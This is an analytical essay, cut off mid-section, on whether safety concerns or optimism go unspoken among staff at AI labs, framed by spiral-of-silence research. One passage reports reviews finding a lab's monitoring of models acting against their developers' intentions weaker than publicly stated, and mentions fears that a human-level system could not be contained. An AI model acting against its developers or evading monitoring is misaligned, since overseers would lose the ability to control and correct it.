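# Whose views go unspoken at AI companies: silence in safety-focused and capabilities-focused labs

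## The spiral of silence and the two kinds of AI company

The spiral of silence is a theory about why people voice some opinions and keep others to themselves. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann developed it in the early 1970s to explain odd movements in election polls. According to the theory, people who think their view is losing support stop voicing it. Their silence makes the view look even less popular, so more of the people who hold it go quiet. Researchers have since tested the idea on topics from abortion to government surveillance, mostly by surveying the general public.

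The theory is also relevant to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their employees disagree about how dangerous the work is. Some have a safety concern, meaning they think their company's AI work could cause a catastrophe or that the company is doing it too recklessly. Others hold a dismissive view, that catastrophic risk from AI is negligible or not worth planning for. Optimists are a third group, who think the risk is real but expect people to manage it. Few employees state their views publicly, apart from those who resign in protest, post online or sign a staff letter. Under Noelle-Neumann's theory, the silent employees need not be alarmed, though people who worry about AI catastrophe often assume they are.

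### How the spiral works

Noelle-Neumann's *The Spiral of Silence* (1974) starts from the claim that avoiding isolation matters more to most people than their own judgement. Noelle-Neumann drew this claim from experiments on conformity, above all those of the psychologist Solomon Asch. Asch placed each volunteer among confederates who all gave the same plainly wrong answer about the length of a line, and most volunteers went along with them at least some of the time.

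That motive creates a loop. People watch those around them to learn which views are common and which are gaining, using what Noelle-Neumann called a "quasi-statistical organ". The picture they form is the climate of opinion, meaning what people in a group believe, rightly or wrongly, that most others in it think. People whose view seems to be gaining talk freely, while those whose view seems to be losing grow less sure of it and say less. Others then hear the first view often and confidently and the second rarely, and they adjust in turn. Noelle-Neumann found an early description of this process in Alexis de Tocqueville's history of the decline of religion in eighteenth-century France, where believers who feared being the last ones left were "more frightened of isolation than of committing an error".

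Noelle-Neumann hypothesised that when people's sense of the present majority conflicts with their sense of the trend, the trend determines whether they speak. Summaries of the theory tend to leave out this role of expectations about the future. Her example was whether West Germany should recognise East Germany. In January 1971 supporters and opponents were about equal in number, and each camp leaned towards thinking that the majority was on its side. But 70% of supporters expected their side to grow over the following year, compared with 29% of opponents. By this reasoning, an employee who thinks that colleagues agree with them today, but that the company is drifting the other way, should already be growing quieter.

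### The German elections and the train test

The theory grew out of a puzzle in the West German election of 1965. Noelle-Neumann (1993), in *Pesquisa eleitoral e clima de opinião*, recalled that her polling institute at Allensbach had spent months asking voters how they would vote and who they thought would win. From December 1964 to August 1965, the two big parties traded a narrow lead in voting intentions. Expectations about the winner began about even, but by late August more than half of voters expected the Christian Democrats to win and 16% expected the Social Democrats to. Late in the campaign, voters moved toward the expected winner, and the Christian Democrats won by 8.6 points.

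Noelle-Neumann took more than six years to find an explanation. Perhaps Christian Democrats had been more willing to wear badges and argue in public, so their side looked stronger than it was, which encouraged them further and discouraged their opponents. She could not establish afterwards why they had been so confident. One possible reason was the Queen of England's visit that year, when television showed the Christian Democratic chancellor sharing in the celebrations.

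In the 1972 election, she could look for the pattern as it happened. Voting intentions again barely moved while expectations of who would win shifted towards one party, this time the Social Democrats. Christian Democrats took off their badges and left their cars without stickers, and the Social Democrats gained about three points in a late swing.

To measure willingness to speak, Noelle-Neumann devised the train test. An interviewer asks people to imagine a five-hour train journey on which someone in their compartment begins to run down a certain party or candidate. Would they like to talk with this person, or would they rather not? The interviewer asks for the respondent's own opinion at another point, so that the analyst can compare how talkative the two camps are. (For countries where few people take long train journeys, the institute had a version with a bus.)

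In the 1974 paper, some respondents expected socialism to establish itself in West Germany. Of those who welcomed the prospect, 53% would have liked to discuss it with fellow passengers, compared with 28% of those who saw it as a danger. The quieter group was larger, with 388 respondents against 229. The gap appeared both among people who followed politics (67% against 43%) and among people who did not (34% against 16%), so a difference in political interest did not explain it.

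Results on two of the twelve topics in the study went against the theory. West Germans who opposed the treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, and those who wanted more influence for the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, made up between 17% and 25% of respondents, yet they were at least as willing to talk as the majority. Noelle-Neumann argued that a long struggle can reduce a losing side to its hard core, people who keep voicing a minority view whatever the social consequences. Some of them grow used to isolation. Later experiments and models address whether such a group can also quiet a majority. The idea of a hard core makes the theory harder to refute, since researchers can always apply that label to an outspoken minority after the fact.

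### A theory without a side

The spiral of silence does not depend on what the opinion is about. Noelle-Neumann likewise concluded from the reversal between 1965 and 1972 that the fear of isolation is a general human trait, unrelated to the position a person takes.

In a hypothetical team of ten at an AI company, five people worry about catastrophe and five think the worry is overblown. At one meeting, three of the worried members and one of the doubters speak up, and everyone concludes that the worried outnumber the doubters three to one. So the doubter who spoke says nothing at the next meeting, and a new colleague could easily think the whole team is worried. If three doubters and one worried member had spoken up first, the same process would have made the team look unanimously unconcerned.

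Which views go unspoken therefore depends on which views seem common at a given lab. Noelle-Neumann wrote in 1974 that statements about public opinion are always "specific to a certain place and a certain time". The theory predicts that optimists and people who dismiss the risks will stay quiet where most people seem worried, and that people with safety concerns will stay quiet where most seem relaxed. The quiet group isn't necessarily small in either case, as the West Germans who feared socialism illustrate.

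It is unclear whether the theory applies inside a company. Donsbach's *The challenge of the spiral-of-silence theory* lists three conditions that Noelle-Neumann set for it: opinion on the subject must be in flux, the subject must have a moral side, so that people on the wrong side look bad as well as mistaken, and the mass media must take a recognisable position. Arguments about AI risk easily meet the first two. The third fits less well, because it is a guess that a company's chat channels, staff meetings and essays by its chief executive play the role that television plays in a country. Donsbach gives the guess some support. In his reading, fear of isolation drives the process, and the media matter only because modern democracies rely on them to learn what others think.

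### How strong the effect is

Researchers have pooled tests of the theory twice, and both times they found a small effect. Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan published the earlier analysis in 1997. According to Griffin's communication textbook chapter *Spiral of Silence*, they combined 17 studies that had compared how much support people thought their opinion had with how willing they said they were to speak in situations like the train test. The average correlation was .05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

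Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018) analysed far more data in *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited*, covering 66 studies and more than 27,000 participants. They found a correlation of .10, which was no weaker online than offline. It rose to .34 when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, which are those people encounter in their own lives.

To picture these correlations, imagine 200 employees. Half feel that their colleagues agree with them, half feel outnumbered, and 100 in total speak up. The correlations then translate roughly as follows.

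| Estimate | Correlation | Speakers among the 100 who feel supported | Speakers among the 100 who feel outnumbered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan | .05 | 52 or 53 | 47 or 48 |
| Matthes and colleagues, all studies | .10 | 55 | 45 |
| Matthes and colleagues, close listeners and obtrusive issues | .34 | 67 | 33 |

At .10, an outsider listening to an evenly divided staff would hear 55 voices on one side and 45 on the other, a modest distortion. In the quiet half of the staff, 100 employees, 55 feel outnumbered and 45 believe that most colleagues agree with them, so an observer who knows only that someone is quiet learns almost nothing about what that person thinks. People also stay quiet for many other reasons, such as shyness, lack of interest or, at a company with secrets, a confidentiality agreement. At .34, by contrast, two out of three quiet employees would feel outnumbered,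 and one camp would sound twice as large as the other.

The average of .10 also includes studies that found no effect or the opposite effect. Fuchs et al. (1991), in *Determinanten oeffentlicher Kommunikationsbereitschaft*, ran a German survey designed to test the central hypothesis. They reported that it refuted Noelle-Neumann, because people's readiness to speak in public was unrelated to whether they thought the majority agreed with them. *The Spiral of Silence Hypothesis* analyzed survey data on the likelihood of nuclear war from 11 countries where either optimists or pessimists had a clear majority. People in the minority talked about the subject more often than people in the majority. That result deserves some weight here because a dispute between optimists and pessimists about a possible catastrophe resembles the one inside AI companies.

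The averages may also understate the effect. Many of the surveys asked about an imaginary conversation. Griffin describes a 2001 study by Dietram Scheufele and colleagues that instead invited people to a real discussion group on biotechnology. The perceived climate of opinion predicted their answers much better than it had in the 17 earlier studies. A correlation measured at one moment also can't show a spiral, which develops over time. Matthes, in *Observing the "spiral" in the spiral of silence*, therefore used a survey on unemployment that questioned people in three waves, and compared changes in the perceived climate with changes in what they were willing to express. The results supported the theory's account of change over time. A tilt of 55 to 45 may change if it affects what people hear the following month.

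Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) found a wider gap on Reddit in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*. They collected 439 responses from members of twelve political communities. They used a language model to propose contentious topics and had members confirm that each was acceptable to discuss, so that a community's rules could not explain the silence. Participants who thought they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time, and they were about half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority. They were more willing to share minority opinions in communities they saw as diverse, and less willing where moderation was stricter. Unlike colleagues at a company, these Reddit users were arguing about politics with strangers under pseudonyms, with no manager in the thread, and could leave without losing a salary.

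### Whose opinion counts

A reference group is the set of people whose approval someone cares about, such as a team, a company or a circle of friends. Noelle-Neumann gave such groups a minor role. She thought people hold back because of the anonymous public, which they know mainly through the mass media. Critics have attacked this point more than almost any other. Donsbach defends it by arguing that friends and colleagues live in the same climate of opinion as everyone else, so what looks like a group's influence may be the indirect influence of the media.

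Most of the later evidence favours the critics. *Bringing Reference Groups Back* (2014) reviews studies in which people's willingness to speak followed the views of those near them more closely than the views of the nation. One of those studies, from 2003, found that employees spoke out more when they had support in their workgroup. *Polls Versus Commenters* (Nekmat, 2019) compared the two kinds of climate in an online experiment. What participants expressed was affected by whether they agreed with the other commenters in a forum, but not by whether they agreed with opinion polls. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'* reports a survey of 1,801 adults about Edward Snowden's leaks on government surveillance. Respondents who expected their friends on social media to disagree were more reluctant to talk about the leaks, both in person and online.

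The national climate still matters in some settings. *Perceptions of Opinion "Climates" and Willingness to Discuss the Issue of Abortion* reports that, in a 1986 survey of 432 residents of Madison, Wisconsin, those who shared the national majority's view on abortion were more willing to discuss it with a stranger. The pattern did not hold for another way of expressing an opinion. It makes sense that national opinion would count most with a stranger, because it is a reasonable guide to what a stranger thinks.

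The phrase "reference group" tends to blur the group whose opinion people are estimating with the people they are talking to. The .34 in the meta-analysis refers to the people they are talking to. Eilders, Gerads and colleagues (2022) report in *Family, friends and taxi drivers in hybrid networks* that feeling outnumbered silenced people more when the listeners were close to them, regardless of whether they felt outnumbered in society or among their friends. Falling out with a friend is worse than falling out with a stranger, even though strangers may object more often.

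At work, colleagues are both the people whose views an employee keeps track of and the people who will hear the remark. AI risk is also about as obtrusive as an issue can be for someone who trains AI models all day. Both facts suggest an effect nearer .34 than .10. However, the meta-analysis measured the .34 effect with family, friends and neighbours, and colleagues fall somewhere between friends and strangers. For AI companies, .34 is therefore a plausible upper figure, but nobody has measured the effect there. The evidence on reference groups more firmly supports the conclusion that national polls about AI are a poor guide to which opinions feel risky to voice at a lab, and that the team's prevailing views are a much better one.

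### Silence and error

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group are wrong about what most members think. Silence can cause it, as it did in the invented team of ten, where an even split came to look like consensus. But either can occur without the other.

Suppose 15 people at a company of 100 hold the dismissive view, everyone knows the number is about 15, and the 15 keep quiet because they know they are outnumbered. The group still judges its own opinions correctly, and only an outsider would be misled. West Germans in 1971 illustrate the opposite case. Opinion on East Germany was evenly split, but only about a fifth of either camp said it was. Many people had apparently assumed that others thought as they did, a habit that can mislead a talkative group as easily as a silent one.

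Researchers detect pluralistic ignorance by asking people for their own view and then asking them to guess everyone else's. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* describes a survey in which participants chose the statement about climate change that best fitted their own belief, then estimated what percentage of their compatriots would choose each one. Comparing these estimates with the real distribution shows how wrong they were. To measure silence, researchers also need to ask people whether they would say any of this aloud.

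Publishing the results of an anonymous poll could quickly end the silence if most of a lab's staff share a worry but each believes that few others do. If a minority keeps quiet because it knows it is a minority, the poll would only confirm its reason for doing so.

### Two kinds of lab

The theory ties silence to the local climate, so the character of each company matters. A safety-branded lab is an AI developer that presents reducing catastrophic risk as its reason to exist. Anthropic is the main example. Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021, and it describes itself as an AI safety and research company.

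A capabilities-focused lab is a developer whose public identity rests on building powerful or useful systems first. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all fit this description, some better than others. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised AI for the benefit of all humanity, and became widely known with ChatGPT in 2022. Google DeepMind grew out of a London start-up that Google bought in 2014 and merged with its Google Brain group in 2023. It is best known for the Go program AlphaGo and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Meta became known in the field for letting people download its Llama models. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe, and it has since merged into SpaceX.

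These labels are rough, partly because leaders on both sides have voiced alarm. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Dario Amodei in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Musk signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, then announced xAI months later. Anthropic also builds some of the most capable models in the world and sells access to them.

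Labels also go out of date. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and disbanded it in May 2024. Someone who joined OpenAI for that work might describe the company very differently from someone who joined a year later to build products.

A company's brand is aimed at outsiders and is distinct from its climate of opinion, which is what employees believe their colleagues think. The brand probably influences that belief, since new recruits use it to judge what sort of colleagues to expect. But if workgroups matter as much as research on reference groups suggests, a safety researcher at Meta may sit among people who share their worries about AI, while an engineer on a sales tool at Anthropic may go weeks without hearing any.

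## The view that silence hides safety concern at every lab

Some pressures on employees are much the same at every AI company, though teams differ in how much worry their members hear. Many employees own shares that gain value as the company grows. They have signed confidentiality agreements, they know that rivals would take advantage of any delay, and they like the people they work with. A worried employee therefore has several reasons to keep quiet that a confident one lacks. On this view, silence hides safety concern at both Anthropic and Meta, whether the company is labeled safety-focused or capabilities-focused.

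### The argument from one-sided penalties

The case rests on four premises:

1. Every leading lab employs people with safety concerns.
2. Pay, secrecy agreements, competition and loyalty make it costly for them to say so.
3. Nothing comparable makes it costly to be reassuring.
4. People voice a view less often when voicing it costs them more.

If all four are true, outsiders hear less concern about safety from every lab than its employees feel. This could happen even without the fear of isolation that Noelle-Neumann describes. An employee could know that the whole team agrees with them and still say nothing in public, because speaking would cost them money or break a contract.

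The conclusion is narrower than the common assumption that quiet employees are worried. Suppose two labs have 1,000 employees each, with 700 worried at the safety-branded lab and 300 at the capabilities-focused one. Because of the penalties, only 5% of worried employees at each lab speak publicly, compared with 10% of the rest.

| Invented lab | Worried share of all staff | Worried share of those who speak | Worried share of those who stay quiet |
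|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-branded | 70% | 54% | 71% |
| Capabilities-focused | 30% | 18% | 31% |

The argument is right that outsiders would underestimate concern at both labs. But so few employees speak up, worried or not, that the quiet ones at each lab are almost a cross-section of its staff. At the capabilities-focused lab, more than two-thirds of the quiet employees aren't worried.

### Private fears and public exits

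There is plenty of evidence that labs employ worried people. In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department on the national security risks of advanced AI. Perrigo (2024) writes in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* that Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and shared some of the employees' private concerns without naming the speakers or their companies. One employee thought their lab was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another feared that their lab could not contain a system with human-level abilities, although the lab expected such systems soon. Many technical staff doubted that security at the labs would stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing their work.

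Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of these people had considered going public but expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did. His account is direct evidence of a penalty, but much weaker evidence of how common the fears were. Harris called the project a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe, and such a project attracts worried people. Gladstone left out company names, so readers can't tell whether any of the remarks came from Anthropic.

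Two months later Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Leike's public explanation that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The American Bazaar reports that Leike also wrote of disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time". So a senior employee had argued the point inside the company well before outsiders heard about it. Leike later led safety research at Anthropic, which suggests that at least one senior insider thought the two companies differed.

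In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about the risks of AI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out how little detail they gave. In press coverage of the letter, one of its organisers, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, made a single specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The lack of detail could mean that secrecy agreements work or that the signatories had little to reveal, so the letter gave sceptics little reason to change their minds. Platformer adds that most OpenAI employees seemed content, and that the vast majority had threatened to quit in 2023 unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom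 it had just fired as chief executive.

The best-known case at Anthropic before the autumn of 2026 was that of Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team and resigned in February 2026. Sharma wrote in a letter to colleagues, also posted on X, that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". This is awkward for Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company. However, The American Bazaar reports that Sharma saw the same failing in themselves and in society at large, described a world in peril from many connected crises besides AI, and planned to study poetry. Sharma did not describe in the letter any particular decision that Anthropic got wrong.

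The same article contains a little evidence that labels do matter. The week before resigning, Sharma published a study of how chatbots can distort their users' view of reality. The economist Tom Cunningham, by contrast, left OpenAI in September 2025, reportedly frustrated that the company had grown reluctant to publish research critical of AI use. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and neither concerns catastrophe, but they suggest that unwelcome findings may have worse consequences for researchers at some companies than at others.

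All these people told their worries to someone who was collecting them, signed a letter or left. An Anthropic engineer who is tired of colleagues' talk of extinction is unlikely to resign in public over it, and will more likely stay and say nothing or take another job without posting about it. The record of departures would therefore look the same whether or not other employees were keeping quiet because they thought their colleagues were too worried. This is the main weakness of the evidence, and more resignations wouldn't fix it.

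Defenders of the argument can reply that they infer silence from the penalties for speaking, many of which are visible in contracts and share plans, and that they need the resignations only to show that worried people exist. They can also compare a lab's internal documents with what it publishes, since that evidence doesn't depend on who chooses to speak.

### Anthropic's private and public risk reports

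METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, was able to make that comparison in 2026. Anthropic had published a report in August on the risks from its models and kept a fuller version private. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the part about models acting against their developers' intentions. They came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had withheld from the public. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

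A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the use of AI to speed up AI research. The reviewers judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

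In both cases the public version was the more comfortable one, even at the company with the strongest safety brand. That helps the argument, though less than it may seem to. The reviewers in both cases agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, so the private report was less reassuring but did not contain a serious warning hidden from the public. A company may also withhold examples of monitoring failures to avoid helping attackers or competitors. And the people who drafted the private version had shared the awkward parts in writing with others at the company, though not with the public.

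The closest thing to a direct comparison of employees at two labs comes from two articles published in late November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who said the gap between the power of AI and human control of it was widening dangerously. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, adds that staff at both companies had begun to suspect their leaders of caring more about winning the race. The complaints at the two companies were strikingly alike, though one might expect them to differ if a company's label decided which fears go unheard. Yet among the researchers Wright describes, who spoke anonymously, some were sure that people would always be able to outsmart and control AI, while others wanted to halt all new training. Without a count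 of each camp at each company, we can't tell from the interviews whose views are more often missing.

### What a warning costs

Financial loss is the easiest penalty to see. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, many of its employees stood to become millionaires or even billionaires, according to Palazzolo in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*. A warning that frightened investors would cost both the employee who gave it and their colleagues money. Employees have the most to lose while their wealth is in unsold shares. Once they have sold enough to afford to resign, money can make them freer to speak. If pay explains their silence, they should therefore be more candid in the years after a listing than in the months before it.

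Some Anthropic employees have promised to give much of this wealth away. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls a recruiter asking whether a new hire would like to pledge two-thirds of their equity, as all the co-founders had. A pledge weakens the selfish motive for silence, but some financial motive may remain, since an employee who has promised shares to a good cause still wants them to be worth a lot.

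Non-disparagement agreements fit this view exactly because they forbid criticism but allow praise, whereas confidentiality agreements protect information whether or not it is alarming. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would remove some of the harsher terms, and it set up an anonymous hotline for concerns. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and promised that the company would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

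California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, has since made some warnings less risky for employees. It protects those who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel. The channel only helps employees who trust it. Even when these measures work well, warnings go to managers or officials, and the public may hear as little as before.

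Preparing to go public could have tightened these limits, because insider trading law makes it risky for employees to trade while they know company secrets, and a company can reduce that risk by telling its staff less. In July 2026, *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026) relayed reporting by The Information that Anthropic was instead considering having ordinary employees sell on schedules they set in advance, so that information could keep flowing freely among staff. Anthropic had not yet decided, and it already restricted who could see its most sensitive research. Press reports on the listing do not appear to mention new limits on what employees may say. The prospect of a listing also did not stop the researcher Jacob Coxon from resigning with a public warning in September, or some colleagues from agreeing with it.

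Competition makes warnings risky for the whole company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic told investors its stance on safety might bring "political backlash". Yet company leaders warn about AI constantly. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, describes a fortnight in June when both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. Randall (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that by September Altman was calling a listing "ill-advised" for OpenAI while Anthropic pressed ahead, the reverse of what the two companies' reputations might suggest.

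These examples count against the idea that labs penalise all warnings. A chief executive can say that AI may end in disaster without admitting anything about a particular product, and the statement may make the product sound impressive. Employees who resign or contact a reporter are usually objecting to something their own company is doing. The idea that labs penalise warnings is much more convincing if it is limited to specific ones, such as a warning that a certain model is unsafe or a certain test was a sham.

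Loyalty may weigh more heavily at a safety-branded lab than anywhere else. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei defends a "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by building AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. An employee who accepts this has a moral reason, as well as financial ones, to hold back a damaging warning. They may think that if Anthropic falls behind, less careful companies will set the standards. Someone at a company without such a mission can criticise it without feeling that they are making the world more dangerous.

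Amodei's reply also contains the best evidence that the label makes a difference. It lists decisions from the previous year that lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, including its support for SB 53 and its strong filters against biological misuse. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, accepts that the losses were substantial but suspects that other considerations left it little choice in several cases. The critic, Nathan Calvin, had his own list, which included Anthropic dropping a commitment to slow or stop development by itself if it could not show that the risks were under control. The decisions Amodei lists make it harder to believe that Anthropic punishes concern as readily as any other lab. But the company's leaders made those decisions, and an engineer who disagrees with the leaders may risk just as much by saying so as an engineer elsewhere.

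### What reassurance costs

The premise that reassurance carries no comparable penalty is the most doubtful of the four, and it gets less attention than the rest of the argument. Confidentiality agreements cover good news too. Vendrov, who had signed such agreements, chose which memories to publish partly by whether they respected the agreements' spirit. An engineer who has watched a safeguard work well may be no freer to describe it than one who has watched it fail. Securities law also restrains reassurance. Before a company lists its shares, US rules restrict statements that might stimulate demand for them, which affects praise more than alarm, and after the listing investors can sue over false assurances. But these rules mostly bind companies and their executives, so an engineer who tells friends that things will probably be fine has little to fear from them.

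Warnings also bring rewards that reassurance does not. By Lichtenberg's figures, Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views, Sharma's about 1 million and Coxon's more than 100 million. An employee who announced that the safety work was going well would be very unlikely to reach even the smallest of those audiences. Few people would give up a career for a week of attention, but public sympathy must make up for some of what people lose when they have already decided to leave.

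Employees can also lose friends by saying that the risk is under control. Many of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and some prominent members of that community turned against the company before the listing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying he knows many researchers who consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". An employee whose friends believe this will not find it easy to disagree with them.

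Most of the penalties in the argument apply when an employee speaks to outsiders. Confidentiality agreements don't stop employees from telling their own team that a model is unsafe, and doing so doesn't move the share price. A manager may still resent it and hold it against them at promotion time. But at a company that recruited its first employees for their fear of AI, colleagues may least want to hear that the fear is exaggerated.

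## The view that optimists and doubters keep quiet in safety-focused cultures

At a company founded out of fear of AI, employees who aren't afraid may find it harder to admit this than their colleagues do to admit fear. People who left good jobs over a danger recognise one another partly by how seriously they take it. A calm newcomer can seem not to understand the problem, or not to care much about it.

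A safety-focused team will also blame people more for false reassurance than for false alarms. If a worried engineer delays a release for a month over a fault that turns out to be harmless, the company loses only that month, but the team believes people could die if a calm engineer lets a dangerous fault through. Optimists can notice this difference in blame without being punished themselves. If they then speak up less than their share of the team would warrant, new recruits will overestimate how widely the worry is shared.

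Financial incentives can also keep optimists and doubters quiet, although the usual argument is that they silence people who are alarmed. Roose observed in *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism* (2023) that Anthropic's preoccupation with safety had improved its image and given its executives more influence with lawmakers. An engineer who told a conference that the danger was mostly hype would undermine part of what the company sells.

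"Optimists and doubters" covers at least three views. One is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, can be solved. Another is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, is not near. The third is the dismissive view that catastrophic risk is negligible. Someone can hold any of these without the others. Dario Amodei thinks very powerful AI is close and that people can make it safe. A researcher who expects superintelligence in fifty years may still think it would be disastrous and spend a career preparing for it. Only the dismissive view implies that a safety-branded lab is wasting much of its effort, so I expect colleagues to receive it most coldly.

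### Dread and calm at Anthropic in 2023

In early summer 2023, Anthropic had about 160 employees and was preparing to release its chatbot Claude 2. It invited Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, to its San Francisco headquarters. Roose had recently written about a frightening conversation with another company's chatbot. Over several weeks he interviewed executives, talked to engineers and researchers, and sat in on product meetings.

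Roose wrote that "dread was a dominant theme", though he had thought he might hear a sunny account of what AI could do for students and patients. One employee regularly had trouble falling asleep because they were worried about AI. Another, over lunch, put the chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within ten years at 20%. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

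Then Roose met Ben Mann, a co-founder who had worked at Google and OpenAI. Mann was the least worried person Roose met at the company. He thought language models would do far more good than harm, and told Roose, "I'm actually not too concerned". Roose at first found this calm "jarring and out of place", but after spending more time there, he found that many of the staff "had similar views".

This supports the theory less than it first seems to. The theory predicts many optimists hidden behind a few loud worriers, but Roose explained that the employees with similar views worried obsessively about what would happen if nobody solved alignment before much more powerful systems arrived, even though they believed it could be solved. His account suggests that hope was common at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that many employees were calm about the risks.

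His report does show that an attentive outsider's first impression was gloomier than his later one, and that hope took longer to emerge. A spiral of silence could produce that pattern, but so could worried people bringing the subject up more often. Imagine that half the staff are mainly worried and half mainly calm, and that a visitor has 20 conversations with each half. The worried staff mention catastrophe in half of their conversations. The calm staff have less reason to raise the subject, and in one conversation out of ten they say that things will probably be fine. The visitor hears worry ten times and reassurance twice, even though nobody has held anything back.

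A visitor's impression has other limits too. The people Roose met were talking to a guest of their employer who was known for being scared by a chatbot. He mentioned a suspicion, common among sceptics at the time, that AI labs exaggerated the danger because it made their products sound powerful. If that suspicion was at least partly right, the people he met expressed some of their dread for his benefit and might have expressed less at an ordinary team meeting. He didn't report asking whether anyone kept their opinions from colleagues, which is the most important question here. He also saw the company only once, and it has since grown many times over and sold shares to the public. We can't learn from his account what an engineer who joined in 2026 thinks their colleagues believe.

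### Whether hope is taboo

The first of the three views is hardly taboo at Anthropic, because the company's leaders regularly express it in public. Mann did so in a national newspaper. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the diseases AI might cure and the poverty it might end if people manage the risks. His "race to the top" argument also makes sense only if careful companies can build powerful AI safely.

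But rank may protect the people who express optimism. The psychologist Edwin Hollander argued in 1958 that group members earn "idiosyncrasy credit" by showing competence and loyalty, which later lets them depart from the group's norms. Anthropic's founders have plenty of this credit. Several of them left OpenAI because they thought it had become too commercial, so people are unlikely to mistake their optimism for carelessness. A new engineer who said what Mann said might get a different response. On the other hand, the founders' example may protect everybody below them, since the engineer can reply that Mann thinks so too. Which effect is larger would depend a lot on the team, and no published evidence settles the question.

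What an optimist says probably matters as much as their rank. Mann said he was calm because Anthropic understood what could go wrong and had "built a ton of mitigations" that he was proud of, which is a compliment to his colleagues. An engineer might also be optimistic about alignment, but say that it is turning out to be easy and that the company could manage with a much smaller safety team. That would tell some colleagues that their jobs aren't needed.

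Despair may also be harder to voice at Anthropic than hope. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that a developer who truly believed language models carried an existential risk should stop building more advanced ones. Amodei answered that researchers need powerful models to study their dangers, and that if conscientious people refused to build AI, only the others would be left. The first answer assumes that the research has a decent chance of working. An employee who thinks alignment is hopeless can't easily accept that, and saying so would mean telling colleagues that their daily work is making a disaster more likely. On this first view, the case that optimists are silenced is weak, because moderate hope may well be the most comfortable thing to express at a company that both fears AI and builds it.

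### Doubts about timing

The best testimony from a doubter who kept quiet comes from a nonprofit. Jessica Taylor worked from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, one of the first organisations to treat advanced AI as a threat to human survival. She was no scoffer. She had turned down a better-paid job at Google because she thought alignment was probably more important than anything she would do there. But Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, recalls disagreeing with the "party line" on how soon AI would match human abilities. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on clear thinking.)

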